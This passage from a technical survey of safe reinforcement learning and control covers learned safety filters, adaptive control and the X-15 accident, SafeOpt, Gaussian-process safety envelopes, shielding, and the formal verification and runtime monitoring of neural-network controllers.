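Adding the filter after training takes less time and leaves a working policy unchanged. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) does this for robot policies, and its constraints hold as long as the quadratic programme has a solution. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand must turn objects without dropping them. Training a filter on top of the frozen policy took about 4 hours, while retraining the policy with a larger penalty for drops would have taken 28–30 hours for most objects and 42 for a wineglass.

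### Filters that learn what is unsafe

The filter for the robot hand is a neural network. Learned filters are useful when nobody can write down a barrier function for the plant, but because they estimate safety from data, they cannot guarantee that the plant will satisfy a hard constraint.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) presents a safety filter for a simulated four-legged robot. A stumble may lead to a fall only several steps later, so a filter that looks one step ahead can react too late. The paper's *safety critic* estimates the probability that the robot will stay upright for the next $H$ control steps. Five networks make this estimate separately, and the filter gives more weight to the lower estimates. The filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies a barrier-like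 condition on the estimate. An extra training term encourages the policy to propose actions close to the filtered ones.

Ju and colleagues compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, while random pushes disturbed the robot. On flat ground, the critic warned of a fall 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall (0.6 s and 0.24 s at 50 steps per second). On uneven ground, which the critic had not seen in training, the averages were 25 and 17 steps. The critic also classed fewer unsafe episodes as safe, 8% against 17% on flat ground and 18% against 25% on uneven ground, but it raised more false alarms. These error rates are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of only about 60% that the paper reports for both predictors.

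With the filter in place, the robot completed more episodes under frequent disturbances than with ordinary training or with a filter that looks one step ahead. Looking further ahead was not always better. A horizon of 25 steps worked best, and one of 50 made the filter too cautious on unfamiliar ground. (The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it isn't clear which value the main results used.)

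This filter is a soft constraint because it misses some falls and may relax its condition where the five networks disagree. Those are unfamiliar states, where errors are more likely.

Learned filters also need examples of failure. Ju and colleagues store unsafe transitions separately and draw 80% of the critic's training samples from them. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a policy through a learned filter with no safety term in the reward, likewise keeps old unsafe transitions so that the filter doesn't forget them. These failures do no harm in a simulator, but a filter trained on a real plant would need data from some of the accidents it is meant to prevent.

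## Adapting online and extending the envelope from data

The wet-road example showed that a fixed envelope can be unsafe or too cautious when the plant differs from what the designers assumed. A system can use measurements from the running plant to revise the envelope or to adjust the controller, as aircraft engineers were doing in the early 1960s.

### Classical adaptive control

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation. A standard example is the Slotine–Li controller for robot arms, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini use as the baseline for their learned additions. If $\phi$ stands for the arm's unknown properties, such as the mass of its load, and $\hat\phi$ for the current estimate of them, the motor torque and the update rule are

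$$\tau=Y\hat\phi-K_d\,s,\qquad \dot{\hat\phi}=-\Gamma\,Y^\top s.$$

Here $s$ combines the errors in position and speed, $Y$ contains known functions of the arm's motion, and $K_d$ and $\Gamma$ are fixed gains. If the arm holds a 3 kg load and the estimate is 2 kg, the arm sags. The error $s$ then raises the estimate until the sag disappears.

The stability proof uses the function

$$V=\tfrac12 s^\top B s+\tfrac12(\hat\phi-\phi)^\top\Gamma^{-1}(\hat\phi-\phi),$$

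where $B$ is the arm's mass matrix. This function falls at the rate $s^\top K_d\,s$, so the tracking error dies away. Since $V$ never exceeds its starting value, the initial error in the estimate limits how far the arm can stray in the meantime. An engineer who knows the heaviest possible load can therefore calculate a worst case. Without that knowledge, the proof guarantees good tracking eventually and sets no numerical limit on the errors before then.

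The proof also assumes that forces depend linearly on the unknown parameters, but friction often does not. On a two-joint arm with nonlinear friction, Cirrincione and Fagiolini's additions cut tracking error by 41% when friction was normal and by 24% when it was more severe.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 and reached an altitude of 108 km. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air and almost useless at the top of a flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96 that adjusted the *gain*, which is how far the control surfaces move for a given difference between the rotation rate the pilot requests and the actual rate.

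NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Suppose the loop becomes unstable when the gain times the effectiveness of the control surfaces exceeds 1. At an effectiveness of 0.25, the gain settles just below 4. If the aircraft descends and the effectiveness doubles, the gain has to drop below 2 before the oscillation grows.

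This worked without air-pressure measurements or an accurate aerodynamic model, and the aircraft responded almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional systems, especially during re-entry. But NASA also lists two weaknesses that appeared in flight. Pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes exceeded its critical value, which made the aircraft's motion diverge.

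On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly yawed off course, entered a spin, and came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, moving the control surfaces at full speed to their limits, and the aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

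The original board investigating the X-15 Flight 3-65 accident recommended a heading display for the control room and screening pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. A later review commissioned by NASA, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

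Barshi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that review with Orr, conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident. They say the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned the pilot. They class the adaptive system as a contributing factor because a fault in it could interfere with the pilot's control and it had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. The structural loads from its oscillation then destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the system off, as he was supposed to do when he changed to manual control.

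Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. The modern controller completed the manoeuvre. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which reproduced much of the accident but not all of it. The result supports the modern controller against the simulated fault, but not their broader conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such controllers.

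### Limiting how far a controller can adapt

NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, has an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. It adapts much less than the X-15's did. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that a conventional controller steers the rocket and the adaptive part multiplies its gain by a factor that is usually 1. The factor rises when the rocket responds sluggishly, falls when rapid oscillations appear in the commands, and otherwise drifts back to 1. It always stays between 0.5 and 2.

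Engineers can therefore examine the whole range before launch, but the analysis is still difficult. Rocket controllers must normally stay stable if the gain doubles or halves, and a twofold change could use up that entire margin. A gain that is safe at every constant value may also cause instability when it varies, so the assessment team calculated how much variation the rocket tolerates.

Routine simulations with random variations had limited value because the conventional controller handled the variations and the adaptive part barely acted. The team therefore added extreme cases, but acknowledged that it might have missed some failure scenarios. The team's formal stability proof required changes to the algorithm and did not cover the mechanism that lowers the gain. NASA also flew the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's response over more than 100 trajectories.

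### SafeOpt: expanding from a known safe point

Limiting a parameter to an approved range works when engineers know a safe range in advance. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with a smaller range and expands it by running tests on the plant.

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections always starts braking 9.8 m from the wall, and the learner must find the fastest safe approach speed. The margin is the distance left after stopping, but the learner has no formula for it. Engineers supply a speed they know to be safe, 8 m/s, and a smoothness bound $L$, which is the most the margin can change per unit of speed. A value of 2 m per m/s is correct for this vehicle up to 10 m/s.

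A *Gaussian process* estimates the margin from the tests. It is a statistical model that gives each speed $v$ a mean $\mu(v)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(v)$, which is small near tested speeds and larger elsewhere. SafeOpt relies on the lower confidence bound $l(v)=\mu(v)-\beta\sigma(v)$. After each test, the certified set grows to

$$S_{n+1}=\big\{v':\ l_n(v)-L\,|v'-v|\ge 0\ \text{ for some } v\in S_n\big\}.$$

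The first test, at 8 m/s, leaves a margin of 3.4 m. If $\sigma=0.2$ m and $\beta=2$, the margin is at least 3 m. It changes by at most 2 m per m/s, so every speed within $3/2=1.5$ m/s of the tested speed, from 6.5 to 9.5 m/s, is safe. A test at 9.5 m/s leaves about 0.78 m. With the same uncertainty, the lower bound is 0.38 m, which certifies speeds up to 9.69 m/s. The true limit is 9.9 m/s, and repeated tests would bring the certified set closer to it by reducing $\sigma$.

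SafeOpt tests only certified settings. It picks the most uncertain setting from those that might be the best and those near the edge of the certified set, where a good result would expand the set. It eventually finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach in certified steps, but it cannot cross an unsafe gap. If a motor vibrates dangerously between 900 and 1,000 revolutions per minute, a search that starts at 800 will never certify 1,100, even if that speed is safe.

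The smoothness bound has to come from prior knowledge, because tests at safe settings may not reveal how steeply the margin falls beyond them. If the margin actually fell by 4 m per m/s above 8 m/s, it would reach zero at 8.85 m/s, and the test at 9.5 m/s would end in a crash.

The factor $\beta$ also depends on an assumption. The appendix of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* gives a standard formula under which the confidence bounds hold for all points and all numbers of tests together, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

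$$\beta_n=B+4\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{\tau_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The term $\tau_n$ measures the most information that $n$ tests could give about the function. The engineer must supply $B$, an upper limit on the function's complexity. With $B=2$, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}=0.1$, $\tau_n=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is about 3.3. The first test would then certify speeds within 1.37 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s.

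### Revising the disturbance bound

SafeOpt certifies settings, each of which is tested on the plant for a whole run. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* uses Gaussian processes to revise an envelope of states. If engineers initially allow braking to vary by 1 m/s² either side of 5 m/s², they must base the envelope on 4 m/s², which requires a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s. If data narrow the variation to 0.4 m/s², they can use 4.6 m/s² and the gap shrinks to 43.5 m.

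The framework repeats four steps:

1. It measures the disturbance, which is the difference between the plant's actual acceleration and the model's prediction.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these differences and takes a 95% confidence interval at each state as the new disturbance bound.
3. It solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation with that bound, which gives a new envelope and a new safety controller.
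4. Until the next revision, it checks recent measurements against the bound. The safety controller takes over at the edge of the envelope, or when the bound has become too doubtful at the current state.

For the check in step 4, suppose the interval is ±0.98 m/s², based on a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If new measurements move the mean to 0.8, the probability that the disturbance lies inside the interval falls from 95% to 64%. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the safety controller would take over even well inside the envelope and steer towards states with a larger safety margin. This is sensible because, for any margin $\alpha\ge0$, the states with $V\ge\alpha$ form a control-invariant set, which remains safe if the bound is correct along its edge.

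The framework's tests used small quadrotor drones that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. In the first test, the envelope stayed fixed, with an allowance of ±1.5 m/s², and the learning policy started with all its parameters at zero. The drone dropped, the safety controller stopped its fall near the floor, and after about a minute the policy was roughly following its reference path. The drone never crashed, although frequent interventions slowed the learning.

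The second test revised the envelope during flight. The first revision, based on 10 seconds of data, made the envelope too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the check in step 4 kept it away from the floor. A revision based on 20 seconds of data gave an envelope between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene in this way again. Data can therefore enlarge an envelope usefully, but the drone depended on a separate check until the first enlargement was corrected.

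In the third test, a fan blew air at the drone from the floor, a disturbance outside the initial allowance of ±2 m/s². The framework did not recompute the envelope in this test. Instead, its confidence check detected that the envelope was wrong and made the drone retreat and stay away from the affected region. Without the check, the drone repeatedly hit the ground.

The 95% probability chosen for the estimated bound applies only to a single state. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the chance that all 100 intervals were correct would be 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but available methods could calculate it for only about 25 points at once. The flights used a faster local check that gives no guarantee for the whole path.

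### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding* (February 2026) applies the backup-set method described earlier to a plant with unknown dynamics, which a Gaussian process learns from data. Before each action, the shield predicts where the fallback controller could take the plant over the next $N$ steps and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid of uncertainty. It allows the policy's action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the small control-invariant set. As the data improve, the ellipsoids usually shrink, and the shield allows more of the policy's actions.

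The shield allows a small risk $\epsilon_t$ at each step, and these risks add up. With $\epsilon_t=10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, an episode is safe with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process is well calibrated.

In simulations of ten tasks, with five training runs each, the shielded policy had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training. The table shows three of the tasks. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian method, and dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) is a shield that requires exact knowledge of the dynamics.

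| Task | Recovery-based shield: reward | DMPS: reward | CPO: reward (safety) | PPO-Lag: reward (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152 (98.0%) | 171 (81.1%) |
| Drive around a difficult obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

Among methods that were always safe, the recovery-based shield had the best reward or tied for it on seven of the ten tasks. The hopping result provides little evidence about learning, because the shield overrode the policy at every step and all the reward came from the fallback controller. The set was too small for the policy to be useful.

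These perfect scores are from the end of training. Violations occurred early on, when the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. The algorithm also starts from random experience, which someone would have to collect safely on a real plant, and it assumes that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution. In one of the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed the paper's statistical tests at 13 of 21 steps, though according to the paper, approximate sampling may explain some failures.

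### The price of zero violations

Learning theorists have studied when an algorithm can avoid violations from the first episode. To do so, it needs some prior knowledge. Suppose the vehicle is at the edge of its envelope and has two unlabelled pedals, a brake and an accelerator. Any rule the learner follows will lead to a crash in at least one of the two possible arrangements. Knowing one safe policy solves this problem, but the learner also needs *slack*, a gap between that policy's cost and the limit.

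Take a soft constraint, under which the vehicle may exceed the speed limit for an average of $b=3$ seconds per trip. The known policy does so for $c_0=1$ second. A new policy looks promising, but the data show only that its average is at most $\bar c=5$ seconds. The learner can still try it on a randomly chosen share $q$ of trips, as long as

$$(1-q)\,c_0+q\,\bar c\le b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{b-c_0}{\bar c-c_0}=\frac{3-1}{5-1}=0.5.$$

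If the known policy used all 3 seconds, $q$ would be zero and the learner could never try the new policy. SafeOpt has the same limitation, because it cannot certify any other point as safe if its starting point has no margin.

The price of this caution is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with using the best permitted policy from the start. Suppose the new policy is the best one, costs exactly $b$, and earns $\Delta$ more per trip than the known policy. Suppose also that after $n$ trips the upper bound on its cost is too high by $w/\sqrt n$. The learner must still use the known policy on a share of trips of at most $w/\big((b-c_0)\sqrt n\big)$. Over $K$ trips, the loss is therefore at most

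$$\frac{2\,\Delta\,w\,\sqrt K}{b-c_0}.$$

With $\Delta=10$ points, $w=2$ seconds and 2 seconds of slack, the loss over 10,000 trips is at most 2,000 points, or 0.2 per trip. Halving the slack doubles this bound. The calculation leaves out the loss from finding the best policy and treats every trip as equally informative, so a real algorithm would lose more.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Wei, 2026) describes Triple-Q, an algorithm that achieves zero constraint violations with regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The algorithm combines optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost and keeps a running total of violations. The constraint limits expected cost, so "zero violations" still allows a crash in a single episode, although Wei presents the result as proof that efficiency and strict safety are compatible.

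### When the plant changes

One objection to fixed envelopes is that, like SafeOpt and the calculation above, they assume that the plant stays the same. The table compares a fixed envelope that assumes braking of 4 m/s² with one revised to 4.6 m/s² using data from dry roads. In each case the vehicle approaches at 20 m/s and brakes fully when it reaches the edge of its envelope.

| Actual braking | Fixed envelope, 50 m | Revised envelope, 43.5 m |
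|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | Stops with 10 m to spare | Stops with 3.5 m to spare |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | Just stops | Hits the wall at 7.2 m/s |
| 3.5 m/s² (wet road, worn brakes) | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | Hits the wall at 9.8 m/s |

The objection is correct, as the last row shows. Fixing the envelope protects the vehicle only against changes that engineers included in the disturbance set. The revised envelope performs better on dry roads because it provides less of that protection. The revised envelope could adapt to worn brakes if the vehicle measured them in time, but a vehicle that brakes gently on most trips collects little data about full braking.

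Slow wear is easier to handle than sudden change. The framework tested on drones can include time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. An engineer can also let a certificate expire. If the margin in the SafeOpt example can shrink by at most 0.1 m a day, a lower bound of 3 m falls to 2 m after ten days, and the certified range narrows from 1.5 to 1 m/s on either side. After 30 days, nothing remains certified without a new test. Wei reports that Triple-Q also extends to changing environments, but any such method needs some limit on how fast the plant changes, because past data from dry roads can't rule out sudden rain.

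The strongest argument for a fixed envelope is that engineers can check the envelope itself before service. If the system revises its envelope from data, they can approve only the revision procedure: the statistical model, its smoothness assumptions, the confidence level and the check between revisions. They would have to show that this procedure produces a safe envelope from any data it might plausibly receive, including the ten seconds of flight data that produced an oversized envelope.

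A compromise is to let data shrink the envelope automatically but require approval before enlarging it. Shrinking can still come too late. If the vehicle is 52 m from the wall at 20 m/s when it detects that its brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², it needs 57 m to stop and will hit the wall at 6 m/s. A low-speed brake test before each approach would reveal the problem while the vehicle could still stop.

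Engineers could also prepare several envelopes in advance, for braking of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 m/s², and use measurements only to choose among them. As with the rocket's limited gain, they could examine every permitted setting before service, but they would also have to verify the switching rule. The vehicle would lose a little performance whenever its true braking fell between two settings, and it would need a safe response, such as refusing to drive, when braking fell below 3.5 m/s².

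## Proving properties of a learned controller before it is used

A frozen neural-network policy is a fixed mathematical function. A computer can therefore prove statements about it that hold for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Proofs about learned controllers establish three different things:

- An *input–output property* concerns the network alone. For example, at 20 m/s the network brakes at 2 m/s² or more whenever the gap to the wall is between 40 m and 50 m.
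- *Closed-loop safety* concerns the network and the plant together. For example, the vehicle stops before the wall from every one of those starting points.
- A *valid certificate* is a function, such as a barrier function, that satisfies its defining inequalities in every state of the operating range.

### Bounding a small network

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), neurons that output $\max(0,x)$ for a weighted sum $x$ of their inputs. Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 m/s, and a network with two ReLUs converts the gap $d$ into a braking rate $b$:

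$$n_1=\max(0,\,d-40),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\,d-45),\qquad b=5-0.5\,n_1+0.5\,n_2.$$

This network brakes at 5 m/s² when the gap is 40 m. Braking decreases to 2.5 m/s² at 45 m and stays there at larger gaps, so the claim that the network brakes at 2 m/s² or more between 40 m and 50 m is true. A network with thousands of neurons is too large to check by inspection, so a verifier computes bounds layer by layer.

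The simplest method uses intervals. For gaps of 40–50 m, $n_1$ lies between 0 and 10, and $n_2$ between 0 and 5. The lowest braking rate that these intervals allow is $5-0.5\times10+0.5\times0=0$, which doesn't prove the claim. The bound is loose because it combines $n_1=10$, which occurs only at 50 m, with $n_2=0$, which occurs only up to 45 m.

*Branch and bound* splits the range and computes a bound for each piece. Between 40 m and 45 m, $n_2$ is 0 and $n_1$ is at most 5, so the network brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more, which proves the property for that half. Between 45 m and 50 m, the interval bound is still 0. Splitting this half into pieces of width $w$ gives a bound of $2.5-0.5w$, so the verifier has to use pieces no wider than 1 m.

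Tracking how both neurons depend on $d$, a technique called *linear bound propagation*, is more efficient. Above 45 m both neurons are active, so the verifier can substitute $d-40$ and $d-45$ into the output. The terms in $d$ cancel, leaving exactly 2.5, and no further split is needed. If a neuron could be either active or inactive within a piece, the verifier would enclose its output between two straight lines.

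A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, however, verifiers can skip most of the patterns.

### ACAS Xu and the state of the art

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its rules originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. For an early prototype, researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its outputs are scores for five possible advisories.

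Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Their algorithm often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before bounds determined whether each of the others was active. Deciding 166 combinations of network and property still took about ten days of computing time, and the algorithm ran out of time on five more.

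One counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the property was a poor description of what the designers wanted.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu combinations within the limit of 116 seconds each. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote one of these tools, Vibecheck, over two months, and it came second overall. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on ACAS Xu and five other sets of claims.

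| Claims about | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for plants with 2–6 states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-grid limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Current tools can prove properties of small control networks, but even the best still fail on some image networks. Cameras also create a difficulty that faster computers won't remove. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that properties about meaning typically have no analytical form. For example, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

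Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN, because they were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Errors are harder to catch when a tool wrongly reports a proof. On a set of 200 claims about image classifiers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be an advance, but the set's designers had removed claims with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose verifiers that report false proofs.

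Rounding causes subtler conflicts. On 50 claims about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other tools each refuted 17, so at least one claim was reported as both proved and refuted. This is probably because the competition accepts counterexamples that miss the stated condition by up to 0.0001. An engineer can guard against such cases by proving slightly more than necessary, such as braking of 2.01 m/s² when 2 is enough. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose that tools output proofs that a separate program could check.

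### Closing the loop

A network that always brakes at exactly 2 m/s² also satisfies the braking claim, but a vehicle starting 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s would hit it at 14 m/s. From the same start, the two-ReLU network stops with 6.25 m to spare because it brakes fully within 40 m of the wall. Showing this requires modelling the vehicle's dynamics. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

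Closed-loop reachability makes that connection. It starts with a set of possible states and repeats three steps:

1. It bounds the actions that the network can choose anywhere in the set.
2. It computes a set containing every state the plant can reach by the next control step, and another containing every state on the way.
3. It checks that neither set contains a failure.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses axis-aligned boxes for these sets. If all the boxes at one step lie inside those of the previous step, later steps can't reach any new states, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

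Boxes are quick to compute, but their errors can accumulate. Suppose a vehicle keeping its lane has a sideways offset $x$ and a suitably scaled sideways speed $y$, and each control step changes them to

$$x'=0.6x+0.6y,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.6y.$$

The vehicle swings back towards the centre, and its distance from the state $(0,0)$ shrinks by 15% per step. If $x$ and $y$ both start within ±0.5, the true offset never exceeds 0.6 m. But after one step the possible states form a tilted square, and the smallest box around it includes corners that the vehicle cannot reach. The next step is calculated from the whole box, which adds more unreachable corners, so the box grows by 20% per step.

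| Step | Largest true offset | Largest offset in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.36 m | 0.72 m |
| 4 | 0.26 m | 1.04 m |
| 10 | 0.10 m | 3.10 m |

With a limit of 1.8 m, the verifier would report a possible lane departure at the eighth step. Failure to certify a controller is therefore not evidence that it is dangerous. Tilted shapes such as zonotopes would remove the error in this example, but with nonlinear dynamics and a real network, each step adds some approximation error whatever the shape. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error but takes more computation.

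It is hard to bound the closed-loop behavior of ACAS Xu this way because the system switches between 45 networks and its starting states cover a huge range. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, round each state to a grid before it enters a network, so the networks behave like a large lookup table. They start from every possible collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, and work backwards one second at a time. At each step, they compute the exact set of earlier states, run the networks on the rounded versions, and keep the states where the networks would issue the required command. If a chain leads back to the edge of the system's operating range, the rounded system is unsafe. They then replay the case on the original networks to check whether the failure is real.

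They found real failures within a minute, despite assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. By comparison, a batch of 1.5 million random simulations found an average of 17 collisions when the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When their altitudes were converging, it took about 14 batches to find one collision.

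When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to 1,000–1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system was safe. The proof applies to the original networks only if the aircraft rounds their inputs in the same way. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, get 2,000 feet closer, so they could pass within 500 feet of each other between checks. Bak and Tran say that established techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

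When verification fails, blocking the last action before the violation may be useless, because failure may already be unavoidable by then. ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, searches backwards for a step at which a different action leads to safety. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. It changes the action only in selected cells. It repaired unsafe controllers on three simulated tasks (adaptive cruise control, docking and driving a car), but it can also end without an answer.

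### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

A certificate's inequalities concern only the next step, so there is no need to follow the plant for many steps. One way to find a certificate is *counterexample-guided synthesis*, in which a learner proposes a function and a verifier searches the whole operating range for a state that violates the inequalities. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and proposes another function.

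Suppose the learner wants a barrier function for speeds up to 20 m/s but has data only from speeds up to 10 m/s.

1. The learner proposes $h=d-2v$.
2. The verifier checks the states where $h=0$. Under full braking, $h$ changes at a rate of $10-v$, so it falls at any speed above 10 m/s. The verifier returns the state $d=40$ m, $v=20$ m/s.
3. The learner adds a ReLU and proposes $h=d-2v-2\max(0,\,v-10)$.
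4. Above 10 m/s, $h$ now changes at a rate of $20-v$ under full braking, which is never negative. The verifier finds no counterexample, and this completes the proof.

The vehicle can just stop from the state in step 2. The first proposal failed because full braking would have taken the vehicle outside the set $h\ge0$, even though it would not have crashed.

The final function requires a gap of 60 m at 20 m/s, where 40 m is enough. A function with $k$ equal straight pieces would require $40+40/k$ metres, so four pieces would reduce this to 50 m. A larger network can thus have a larger certified envelope, but the verifier has more to check.

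The competition results show progress on the verifier's half of the loop. Three tools decided all 12 claims about safety certificates, whose networks had 1,000–4,000 parameters, within time limits totaling about 0.3 hours. Six of these claims were false, so such claims do need checking. The 80 stability claims about the quadrotor had time limits averaging less than 30 seconds, but they concern a small ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. They apply to the real equations only if the approximation error is bounded.

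In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), counterexample-guided synthesis also works for a system whose dynamics contain a sine, which rules out the older method of sum-of-squares programming. In another test, it found certificates under two sets of conditions but failed under a third, with both network sizes tried. A failed search may therefore be due to the choice of conditions rather than a fault in the controller.

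Other recent work speeds up the verifier. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the bounding technique described above. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports gains over existing approaches, especially for high-dimensional systems.

### Checking the proof's assumptions in service

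Every closed-loop proof is about a model of the plant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) therefore combine a proof with run-time monitors. They prove a control model safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. One monitor restricts the learner to actions the proof covers. Another compares each observed change of state with what the model allows.

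Suppose the proof assumes that full braking delivers between 4 and 5 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s should then slow to 19.5–19.6 m/s after a tenth of a second of full braking. A measured speed of 19.65 m/s implies braking of only 3.5 m/s², so the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer let the learner try other actions in that situation because the model no longer shows which ones are safe. This can help if the original plan is failing, but the outcome is not guaranteed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the same prover for neural-network car controllers.

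A single measurement is less informative when the plant is random. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a statistical test for such plants. The certificate is a function $B(s)\ge0$ that is at least 1 outside the safe set and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most $B(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A certificate learnt from data may violate the expected-value condition, either from the start or after the plant changes.

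The monitor places a bet against that condition at every step. It starts with a score of $M_0=1$ and updates it by

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,[B(s_{t+1})-B(s_t)]\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t\ge0$ depends only on earlier data from the same episode and must be small enough that the score cannot become negative. If the certificate holds, the score cannot rise on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$. It can check the score after every step without increasing the chance of a false alarm, whereas repeating an ordinary statistical test would increase that chance.

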